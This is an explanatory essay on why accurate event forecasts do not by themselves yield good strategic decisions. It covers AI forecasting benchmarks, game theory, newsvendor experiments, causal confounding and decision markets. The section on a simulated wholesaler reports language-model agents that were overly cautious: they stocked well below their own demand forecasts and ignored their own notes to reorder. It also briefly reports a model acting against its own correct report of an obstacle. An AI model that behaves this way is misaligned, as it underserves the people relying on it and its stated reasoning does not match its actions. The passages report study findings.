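# Predicting events versus choosing actions against adaptive opponents

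## What is the difference between forecasting an event and choosing a move?

Forecasting means estimating how likely a future event is. In game theory, strategy means choosing what to do when the result also depends on what other people do. Choosing well requires some forecasting, but the tasks are different. A meteorologist is finished after announcing a 70% chance of rain, but a general deciding where to cross a river has to account for an enemy who will move troops once the boats appear and may have lit campfires in the wrong place to fool the scouts.

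AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. It therefore matters in practice which parts of strategic planning a perfect forecaster would still lack, a question that used to be mostly theoretical. The answer depends largely on which kinds of questions the forecaster can answer perfectly, and current forecasting tests cover only some of those kinds.

### What a forecasting test asks

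A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event, defined precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper behind one of the main tests of AI forecasters, gives the example of whether a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, asked whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock market listing before March 15.

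The usual grade for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives the OpenAI filing a 20% chance. If the company does not file, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If it does, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong. One who answers 50% to everything, whom the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calls a "perpetual fence-sitter", scores 0.25 every time. A test averages these scores over many questions.

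Squaring the error rewards a forecaster for reporting what she believes. If she believes an event has a 20% chance and writes 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she writes 10% or 30% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.17. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Even someone who knew the exact probability of every event would average 0.16, not 0, on questions with a true chance of 20%.

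Forecasters also care about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the events they put at 70% should happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

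A forecaster's score also doesn't mean much until someone else has answered the same questions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so testers have to compare forecasters with each other.

Metaculus has published the instructions it gives its own AI forecasters for yes-or-no questions. Each forecaster receives the question, some background and a summary of the news. It must then write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no and one that ends in yes. After a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly, it must give a probability as its last line. The instructions don't include a step for deciding what anyone should do.

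### Where AI forecasters stand

Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI systems ("bots") on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question that season. The points are based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, not on the Brier score (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*). The lead was much smaller than in earlier seasons, when the professionals were ahead by 20.03 points (second quarter of 2025) and 1.25 points (spring 2026). It is also statistically insignificant, with a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94 times in 100. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

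ForecastBench results support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model then in the sample, and projected parity for late 2026. The institute's July 2026 statement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. Those questions often concern novel, one-off events, where looking up base rates helps less.

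Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute was comparing improving machines with human forecasts from 2024. The company has a commercial interest, but the weakness is real, and the institute lists it among its own caveats. This problem does not affect the Metaculus result, because the professionals there answered the same questions in the same season as the bots. Both results can fairly be read as showing that machines nearly match skilled human forecasters on questions of this kind.

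### Choosing among other choosers

Forecasters have very little effect on the events in these tests. Tesla will deliver the same number of cars in a given quarter whether a contestant says 30% or 60%. Some forecasts do change the events they concern, but those are of little use to test designers.

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, made the contrast between weather and other people a starting point for game theory. It compared Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with someone who has to trade with others. Crusoe has certain goods and certain wants, and he tries to get as much satisfaction as he can. The calculation may be long, but he controls everything in it except things like the weather. He can handle those with statistics, by working out how likely each kind of season is and planting whatever does best on average.

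A trader's result depends both on his own decisions and on those of other people, who are trying to do well for themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They argued that the trader cannot treat the variables other people control, which they called "alien", as a matter of chance, because he acts on what he expects of the others and they act on what they expect of him. Rainfall, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's guess about what a farmer will plant. Adding goods to Crusoe's island would only lengthen his calculation, but adding a second person would change the kind of problem he faces. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that each participant's influence might become negligible in a very large market, which would return a trader to the simpler problem by letting him take prices as given, but they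 regarded this as an unproven hope.

A game, in their sense, consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of moves. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that player. Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows the difficulty. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them together. If the coins match, Even takes both, and if they differ, Odd does. Even's payoff stands first in each cell:

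| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose Even has a forecast that Odd will show heads with probability 0.7. Showing heads then earns Even 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on average, and showing tails earns −0.4. Heads is Even's best response, the move with the highest expected payoff given a forecast of the other player's moves. So far, Even is in the same position as Crusoe deciding what to plant. But Odd can make the same calculation. If Odd expects Even to show heads, Odd's best response is tails. Even's best response to that is tails, Odd's best response to that is heads, and the cycle repeats. In every cell of the table, one player would have done better by showing the other side of the coin.

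A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium if both players must pick a definite side, but it has one if they can use mixed strategies, which are random choices with fixed probabilities. If Odd shows heads and tails with equal probability, Even's average payoff is 0 whatever Even does. The same is true for Odd if Even plays this way, so when both do, neither can gain by changing strategy. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* gives this as the game's only equilibrium and adds the mathematician John Nash's general result that, under certain restrictions, every game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Against an opponent who plays this way, the best possible forecast is 50% for each side.

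Real opponents have habits, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's objection to statistics goes too far if taken literally. If Odd has shown heads seven times in ten, Even would be foolish to ignore it, and the best-response sum above makes use of it. But the 0.7 is less stable than a rainfall average, because Odd may change strategy after noticing that Even is winning too often.

Later writers call a choice parametric when the chooser can treat the surroundings as fixed, or as random in some fixed way, and strategic when the surroundings include other people who also anticipate and react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with Shakespeare's Henry V, who has his French prisoners killed at Agincourt in full view of the enemy. Henry's stated reason is parametric: the prisoners may free themselves and threaten his position. A game theorist could have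 given a strategic reason. Henry's own soldiers saw the killing and knew that the French had seen it too, so they could expect no mercy if they lost, which gave them a strong reason to stand and fight. An estimate of how likely the prisoners were to break free would have helped Henry assess only the first reason.

### Three grades of forecast

People use the word "forecast" for answers to quite different questions. In a hypothetical case, an airline is the only one flying between two cities and worries that a rival will start flying the route.

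An *event forecast* is a probability that something will happen, given without regard to what the forecaster or its client does. For the airline, it might be a 40% chance that the rival will be flying the route at the end of next year. ForecastBench and Metaculus mostly score this kind of forecast. The airline can use the 40% in its budget, but it can't decide from that number alone whether to do anything about the rival.

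An *action forecast* is the probability of an outcome if somebody takes a particular action. Suppose the chance is 20% if the airline cuts its fares this month and 50% if it doesn't. In the simplest case, a forecaster who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a fare cut combines these into the 40% event forecast: ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 50% = 40%. So the event forecast can be exactly right, and the airline may still not know that cutting fares would more than halve the risk.

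A *plan forecast* is the probability of an outcome if someone follows a whole plan, including how others react along the way. The airline might plan to cut fares now, add a second daily flight if the rival announces the route anyway, and raise fares again in the autumn if it doesn't. The chance that the rival ends up on the route might then be 35%, which is worse than the 20% for the fare cut, even though the plan begins with the same cut. The rival may guess that the cheap fares won't last and wait for the autumn. The 20% forecast depended on a different assumption about what the airline would do after the cut.

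The rival is an *adaptive opponent*, one whose later moves depend on what you did or on what it expects you to do. The gap between an action forecast and a plan forecast is often small without such an opponent, but it can be most of the problem when there is one. A "perfect forecaster" might mean a machine that always gets the 40% right, one that can also supply the 20% and the 50%, or one that can take any plan the airline writes down and return its 35%. Only the first, which is the least demanding, resembles what the public leaderboards measure.

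People read forecasting scores as evidence of strategic judgment. Metaculus describes forecasting as a key skill "enabling planning, risk assessment, and decision-making". *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) studies language models in a prediction tournament about ventures. It defines strategic foresight as the capacity to predict accurately how uncertain, high-stakes strategic matters will turn out, and calls it "the cognitive engine for strategic choice". One of its examples is anticipating what negotiation partners will do. But negotiating also involves deciding what to offer them, which a score for accurate predictions doesn't measure.

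De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and thinks machines are now close to human performance at forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he suggests that the harder problem may be how to use accurate forecasts. He argues that decision makers struggle to know what to do with the probability of one outcome on its own, and that they need to know what would make it more or less likely and to compare many alternatives. In the terms above, they want action and plan forecasts.

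Accurately forecasting the effects of moves does not guarantee good choices. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested AI models on forecasting the effects of changes to a company and on choosing a plan for it. The model Astra had the best forecasts and the most valuable plans, worth 6.8% of the cost of running the company unchanged, though its lead over six other models was too small to be confident in. Two less accurate forecasters, Haiku and Luna, improved by similar amounts, 62% and 59%, on a baseline that assumed the changes would have no effect. But Haiku's plans were worth between 5% and 7%, while Luna's were worth 0.7%, mainly because some of them cost more than leaving the company alone.

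## What has to be added to a forecast before it yields a decision?

Even without an opponent, a decision needs more than probabilities. The chooser also needs a list of possible actions and a payoff for each way an action could turn out. Decision theory combines them into an expected payoff, which is the average of an action's payoffs, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

expected payoff of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × payoff of the action in that outcome)

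The best action is the one with the highest total. A forecaster supplies only the probabilities.

### Two shopkeepers with one forecast

Suppose two shopkeepers each sell a perishable product for 12 francs a unit and throw away whatever is left. They share the best possible forecast, which is that each shop's demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. Anna pays her supplier 3 francs a unit and Ben pays 9. They have to order before they know the demand.

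The 150th unit sells if demand reaches 150, which has a probability of 151/300, or about 50%, so it brings in about 6.04 francs on average. Anna gains an average of 3.04 francs by ordering it, and Ben loses 2.96. If they go through the units one at a time, Anna should stop at 225, because the 226th has a 25% chance of selling and only breaks even. Ben should stop at 75, because he needs a 75% chance of a sale to cover his costs. Anna is right to order three times as much as Ben, although they agree about demand.

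These prices come from a classic experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon, whose participants ordered too little of the cheap product and too much of the expensive one. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated the experiment with six language models, and all six made both mistakes. GPT-4 barely reacted when the price tripled, ordering 184 units on average at Anna's cost and 171 at Ben's.

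### Thinking of the options

A planner first has to think of the options, whereas a forecaster is given a question to answer. Ben could look for a cheaper supplier, take orders in advance or sell something else, but the demand forecast doesn't include any of these options.

Even a very short list of moves produces a huge number of plans when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose a company decides each quarter whether to advertise, then sees its sales rise or fall. A complete plan specifies a move for every possible sequence of results so far, so a plan for five quarters covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points. With two moves available at each, there are 2³¹ complete plans, or about 2.1 billion. Putting them all to a perfect plan forecaster, at one per second, would take 68 years. A sixth quarter would raise the number of plans to 2⁶³, about 9 billion billion.

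One shortcut is dynamic programming, a method the mathematician Richard Bellman developed. It starts with the last quarter, finds the best move for every situation the company could be in by then, and works backwards. The company could face at most 341 histories of moves and results (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256), and it only has to compare two moves in each. If different histories lead to the same situation, it has even fewer comparisons to make.

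Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, used this approach for telephone support. Their agent helps customers whose phones don't work, and its best move depends on a few facts, such as which checks it has already made. They counted 18,254 different messages in 1,721 practice conversations, but only 69 different situations. They estimated the probabilities and costs, then solved for the best move in each situation. A simple program that carried out this solution without any language model solved 90 of 114 test cases. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 on its own, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111.

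A support guide already listed the checks for the program, an advantage that planners often lack. Vatsa and Eiers also tried their method on bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, where the main work is writing new code. The program could settle only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns in advance there, compared with 98% of Opus's turns in telephone support. Computers can search a long list of plans efficiently, but someone still has to come up with the possible moves.

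### Which question to ask

A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change what the buyer does. Without further information, Ben's best order of 75 units earns him 114 francs on average. If he knew the exact demand before ordering, his average would rise to about 452, so he should pay up to 338 francs for a perfect demand forecast. A perfect forecast of how many of his customers will wear hats is worth nothing to him because it wouldn't change his order. Ben can't work out the value of either forecast from the forecast alone, because he also needs to know his prices and the orders he could place.

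If he wanted the forecaster to tell him which question to ask, he would have to put this in a form that has an answer, such as "How much more will I earn if I find out tomorrow's demand?" By then he has already thought of the demand question and decided that earnings are what matter. The reply also gives him no information about questions he hasn't thought of.

*Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tests how well AI agents make this choice. In each of 1,251 cases, an agent sets the capacity for one day of electricity demand or London cycle hire, either a day or a week ahead. It can use simple methods for free or buy forecasts from three specialised forecasting models, whose prices depend on the model, how much past data it uses and how far ahead it looks. Each unit of unused capacity costs 0.3, while each unit of shortage costs between 1 and 2, depending on the time of day, so the agent,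 like Anna, should usually set capacity above the middle of its forecast.

Nagashima scored the decisions and the spending, not forecast accuracy. Half of the score is the extra loss compared with knowing demand in advance, and half is the share of the forecast budget spent, so lower is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and spent 2.5% of its budget. Always buying the forecast from Chronos-2, one of the larger models, led to almost the same losses but scored 0.87 because it used nearly the whole budget. A free rule based on past demand for the same hour of the day scored 0.51. Every language model except Astra did worse than this rule, partly because many of them submitted invalid plans.

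In one case, the model Gemma 4 12B used 91% of its budget on forecasts that ended before the day it was planning for. However accurate they were, they didn't cover the period that mattered for the plan. The model then submitted a plan from one of the free methods.

The goal also affected which forecasts Astra bought. On 16 cases, Nagashima told it either to minimise losses alone or to count the cost of forecasts as well. When it had to count the cost, Astra spent 98.5% less on forecasts, and its losses rose by only 1.6%. Nagashima chose to weight losses and spending equally, but Astra also ranked first under two other weightings.

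### Who supplies the goals?

Some economists and political scientists argue that better AI forecasts will make people more important, because forecasts supply probabilities but not payoffs. Goldfarb and Lindsay make this argument about war in *Prediction and Judgment* (International Security, 2022). They write that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgment it has to be combined with. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they define judgment as "the specification of payoffs" and compare it to butter, which people want more of when bread gets cheaper. Every additional forecast is another occasion for somebody to decide what the outcomes are worth. If a machine estimates an 80% chance that a truck is carrying soldiers, an officer still has to judge how bad it would be to hit a truck full of civilians.

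The economic model behind the argument comes from *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018). In one example, a bank has to approve or refuse a card payment. The choice is obvious if the bank is certain whether the payment is honest or fraudulent. If it is unsure, it has to compare the cost of turning away an honest customer with the cost of paying a thief. Judgment, in the model, means working out such payoffs, and it takes effort for every situation that might arise. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment make each other more valuable as long as judgment isn't too difficult. If judgment is too difficult, the decision maker chooses the safe option whatever the forecast, so a better forecast is useless.

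Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can take over where people can specify the payoffs in advance, because one human judgment then covers many cases. They expect this in logistics and administration, but not in strategy and command, where data are scarce and people disagree about the goals.

The best reply is to reject an assumption that Agrawal and colleagues state openly, that finding the payoffs is "not a prediction problem". What a person wants is a fact about that person, and a machine could try to predict it from her past choices or her answers to questions. A fall in the cost of prediction would then also lower the cost of judgment and leave less for people to do.

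Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the values that would best explain a series of choices. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a small language model that had to find a key and reach a goal in a grid of cells and walls. The values they inferred predicted 45% of the model's moves in new situations, a modest success in a very simple setting, where a random guess among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. The technique also relies on choices being a good guide to values. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way and walked into it anyway, which an observer who took its moves at face value would mistake for a preference for hitting walls.

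The reply weakens the claim that humans must do the judging, since the expected-payoff formula works the same whoever supplies the payoffs. But the payoffs would still be a separate input. A machine that can predict what the general wants and what the parliament wants still needs a rule for whose preferences to follow. It also has no preference to predict when people face a choice so new that they haven't formed one.

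### Acting on the forecast

An agent can have a forecast, a clear goal and a list of options, and still fail to combine them. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, found many such failures in a simulated business, where an AI model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the model starts a new conversation with only its own notes from earlier days. It can look up sales records, compare suppliers' offers and place orders. Its score depends on how much value the business has gained or lost by the end.

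Bansal and colleagues ran 16 leading models in 859 graded runs. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a scripted program that followed wholesalers' usual practices made $10,795.

For nine of the models, the researchers also looked for every time a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand for a product. They found 136 cases and compared each forecast with the amount the model then had in stock. In 107 cases (79%), the model stocked less than 60% of its own forecast. The comparison measures only whether purchases matched forecasts, so it doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate. The sample is small for nine models that made purchasing decisions every day, and the models may have behaved differently when they didn't write down a number.

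Caution could in principle justify buying so little. Ben's best order is only half his average demand, so stocking below 60% of a forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. Fresh produce spoils, and money spent on broccoli isn't available for anything else. When the researchers gave a smaller model general wholesaling advice with no cap on its stock, the cost of its spoiled goods rose from $6,300 to $12,800 a quarter.

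Other results suggest that the models were too cautious. All nine bought 5% to 42% less by weight than the fixed rule, and the runs with smaller purchases tended to earn less. That is only a correlation, and Astra beat the rule while buying less. For a more direct test, the researchers took 50 cases in which a product had often been out of stock for a week and Astra or another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had written a note to order more. The models had followed their own notes in only 8 of the 50. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the extra orders placed, the business gained value equal to 1.3% to 2.7% of its sales.

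The replays covered the notes about restocking, not the 107 low orders. Nobody has calculated the best order in each of those 107 cases, and some of the low orders were probably sensible. But caution doesn't explain well why a model would decide it needs more stock and then not order it. After broccoli had been sold out for seven days in a row, Astra recorded the problem but kept ordering too little, and it ran out on nine of the next ten days.

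Experiments with older models also count against caution as a general explanation. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B ordering problems like Anna's and Ben's. The models' errors persisted when every possible order made a profit, so there was no loss to fear, and when the researchers supplied the formula for the best order. Models in Ben's position also order too much of an expensive product, which a cautious buyer would not do.

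If a model forecasts well but chooses badly, a program can use the model's forecasts to make the choices. Vatsa and Eiers tried this in a simulated coding job in which they knew the true probabilities. When a language model chose its own moves, a task took between 32.2 and 33.0 minutes on average. When a model only estimated the probabilities and a program calculated the best moves from them, a task took 29.9 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. The model's estimates were therefore good enough, and all of the avoidable delay came from how it used them. However, the program could only choose among moves that the researchers had listed, using the times they had assigned to each.

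## Why can an accurate forecast mislead about the effect of an action?

To work out an action's expected payoff, a person needs the probability of each outcome if she takes that action. Past records usually show only how often each outcome followed when other people took it. The two can differ because people's reasons for acting often affect the outcome too. A forecaster who learns from the records can therefore be right about every frequency and still lead her to choose the worse action.

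Medical statistics contain many such cases. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), notes that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. An insurer could use this figure to predict deaths. But people with high levels are also richer and thinner and smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

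### Firms that cut their prices

Suppose half the firms in an industry are in financial trouble. Troubled firms cut their prices 80% of the time and healthy firms 20% of the time. A price cut helps both. It lowers a troubled firm's chance of failing within a year from 40% to 30%, and a healthy firm's from 10% to 5%. Among 1,000 firms, the results would look like this:

| | Cut prices | Kept prices |
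|---|---|---|
| **Troubled firms** | 400, of which 120 fail (30%) | 100, of which 40 fail (40%) |
| **Healthy firms** | 100, of which 5 fail (5%) | 400, of which 40 fail (10%) |
| **All firms** | 500, of which 125 fail (25%) | 500, of which 80 fail (16%) |

A forecaster who knows only whether a firm has cut its prices should give a 25% chance of failure after a cut and 16% otherwise. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and nobody with the same information could get a better average Brier score. But a manager who used them to decide whether to cut prices would conclude that a cut raises the risk of failure by nine percentage points.

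We can find the effect of a price cut by considering a firm chosen at random, whose condition doesn't influence whether it cuts prices. The firm has a 50% chance of being in trouble, so its risk of failure is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% if it cuts prices and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% if it doesn't. Cutting prices therefore lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points, at least while rivals don't respond with cuts of their own.

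The observed failure rate of 25% is higher than 17.5% because 80% of the firms that cut their prices were already in trouble. A price cut is therefore evidence of trouble, though it doesn't cause the trouble. Statisticians write P(failure | cut) for the 25% and P(failure | do(cut)) for the 17.5%. "Do" means somebody sets the action from outside, regardless of the usual reasons for it.

The table alone doesn't show that cutting prices is a good idea. Suppose the price cuts came first and caused the trouble by draining firms of cash, so that 80% of firms that cut prices got into trouble and only 20% of the others did. The table would contain the same numbers, but cutting prices would raise the risk of failure from 16% to 25%. A forecaster who could predict every number in the table would still need to know whether the price cuts or the trouble came first to decide whether to recommend a cut.

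### When the gap closes

One reply is that the forecaster simply knew too little. If she could tell which firms were in trouble, she would forecast 30% with a cut and 40% without one for those firms, and 5% and 10% for the healthy ones. All four numbers give the correct effect of a cut. In general, seeing an action and taking it lead to the same forecast once the forecaster has used everything that the chooser's decision depends on. (She can ignore influences on the decision that have no other connection with the outcome, such as a manager's coin flip.)

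The economist Robin Hanson makes this reply in *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias. He says that in betting markets the two estimates differ only if the person deciding has information that the prices don't reflect. He is correct, so a forecaster who knew everything the chooser knows could give sound advice. But that standard is hard to meet, because managers know things about their own firms that outsiders don't, and a company trying to learn from a rival's past moves usually can't find out why the rival made them.

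Even with full information, the records can also lack the cases needed for comparison. If every troubled firm cut its prices, the records wouldn't show what happens to a troubled firm that doesn't. A forecaster could then predict every firm's future correctly but have no basis for the 40%.

### Predictors that imitate experts

An AI system can make the same mistake if it treats its own moves as evidence. A sequence predictor, such as a language model, learns to predict what comes next. If it is trained on records of what an expert did and what happened afterwards, an easy way to turn it into an agent is to have it predict the expert's next move and then make that move itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* why this can fail when the expert knew something that the agent doesn't.

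In a simple example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A predictor trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the predictor has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random and has a 50% chance of finding the prize. But before looking inside, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the chosen box always contained the prize in its training data. It would make the same prediction if it had picked the other box.

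The mistake can grow when an agent makes a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent that imitates the expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. The correct calculation lowers machine 3's chance of being the best to about 8%. But if the agent treats its own move as if the expert had made it, the move counts as strong evidence that machine 3 is the best, and the chance rises to 33%.

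An agent that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs of 20 plays each. In one of them, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five of those plays. An agent that used the correct calculation chose the best machine in at least four of the last five plays in each of its three runs. The calculation shows why the problem occurs, but six short runs don't show how often it occurs in practice.

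The remedy is for the agent to treat the results of its moves as evidence, but not its choice of those moves. This is harder in a language model, because it predicts each word from text that includes its own earlier output. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, but it mentions cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

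Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is negligible when the agent's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, the same condition that closes the gap for the firms. Otherwise, they suggest training the agent with an expert who shows what she would have done in each situation the agent reaches. Even unlimited recordings of experts are not enough unless the designers add assumptions about what the experts knew. How to build such assumptions into training was an open problem when they wrote. Standard reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its moves bring, avoids the mistake because it doesn't treat the agent's own moves as evidence about the world.

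### Forecasts that nobody can check

A forecaster who knows the true effect of every action still needs a reason to report it honestly. Proper scores reward honest forecasts of events, because the event either happens or doesn't. With forecasts about actions, only the action taken has an outcome to score. If an airline cuts its fares, nobody will find out whether a rival would have entered the market had the fares stayed the same.

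In 1999, Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the outcome of each possible action and the decision maker uses their forecasts to choose one. The organisers then cancel the bets on all the other actions. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* how a trader can profit from lying in such a market.

In one example, a company has to invest in either solar or wind power. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will choose whichever looks more likely to make a profit, and it pays traders for improving the forecast for the chosen investment.

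If the trader is honest, the company chooses wind. She had nothing to correct in the wind forecast, so she earns nothing. If she says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. By her own beliefs, that correction improves the expected Brier score from 0.33 to 0.22. The company makes what she considers the worse investment and never finds out that she lied about wind.

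Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with first noticing this problem, in 2010. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring method can make honesty an expert's single best policy if the forecasts fully determine the client's choice, as when the client always takes the action that looks best.

Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for markets, where every action must have some chance of being taken for honest forecasting to be each trader's best choice. Suppose the company will never choose wind under the current forecasts, and two traders disagree only about wind. Each trader expects the same earnings as the other from any given forecast, so the same forecast is best for both, but it can't be honest for both because they disagree about wind.

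To restore honesty, the company has to choose at random, with at least a small chance of taking each action, and divide each payment by the chance of the action it took. Suppose it takes the better-looking investment 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and pays one franc per point of Brier score. If the trader forecasts honestly, the company has a 5% chance of choosing solar and multiplies the payment for solar by 20, so she expects 0.05 × 20 × 0.11 = 0.11 francs. If she lies about wind, she still expects 0.11 francs for correcting the solar forecast. But there is now a 5% chance that the company chooses wind and charges her 20 times over for making that forecast worse. This costs her 0.16 francs on average, so she expects to lose 0.05 francs overall by lying.

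Random choice wouldn't be enough without the larger payments, because the trader would expect about half a centime for honesty and 10 centimes for lying. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students will neglect the questions she is less likely to mark, unless those questions count for correspondingly more.

The company can make the chance of a worse choice as small as it likes, but not zero. The smaller the chance, the larger the payment when that choice is made. If the chance is one in a thousand, the payment is multiplied by a thousand. Chen and colleagues and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) both point out that traders don't need to know the exact chances in advance. They only need to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen, which may be hard to believe when one of the actions is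 closing a factory or starting a war.

Chen and colleagues also suggest asking a single expert which action to take, which avoids random choice. If the company wants the highest expected profit, for example, it can pay the expert a share of the profits so that they both want the same action. The company gets good advice but no forecasts to check it against, and it must decide what counts as a good outcome before writing the contract.

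*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of something the company can observe whichever action it takes. For example, the company might ask for the average wind speed and hours of sunshine at the two sites, and measure both. It could then always take the action that looks best. However, somebody still has to work out how wind speed and sunshine translate into profits, and the scores don't reflect whether that calculation is right.

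### The 2025 dispute over decision markets

Even honest traders can report the wrong kind of probability for choosing an action. Hanson's broader proposal, futarchy, is that people should vote on their goals and let decision markets choose how to reach them. In June 2025, Dynomight argued that this doesn't work because the prices show what tends to happen when somebody takes a decision, not what the decision would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, had already made the same objection.

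Suppose people trade contracts on the firms in the price-cut example. Each contract pays $1 if a firm fails, and the exchange refunds traders' money unless the firm cuts its prices. Traders who can't tell which firms are in trouble should pay 25 cents for this contract and 16 cents for one that is refunded unless the firm keeps its prices. Both contract prices are accurate, but a manager who compared them would wrongly choose to keep prices.

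Letting the market prices make the decision might solve this, because the manager's private information would no longer matter. Dynomight responds with a thought experiment about two coins. Traders can buy contracts on either coin, and each contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance).

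Coin A is slightly better, but traders who expect the truth about coin B to come out before the market closes should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, they will win a dollar. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and they will get their money back. They can hardly lose, so they should be willing to pay almost a dollar.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, then actually ran this market and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025). This is strong evidence that people respond to the incentive, although few real decisions come with a scheduled announcement that settles the question.

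Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that the distortion requires new information to come out after traders set a price but before somebody decides. To avoid it, an organisation can use the prices from just before the decision, announce the timing clearly and let people with inside information trade. Dynomight had conceded that the coin prices were correct by the time the market closed.

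Dynomight also described a harder case where nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out, so the truth comes out first only half the time. Buyers of B win with probability 59% and get their money back with probability 20.5%, which makes a fair price about 74 cents. If the trick coin had only a 50% chance of being always heads, the fair price would still be 67 cents, and an early close would lead the organiser to flip a coin ten points worse than A. Hanson accepts that prices are biased in this case. He proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

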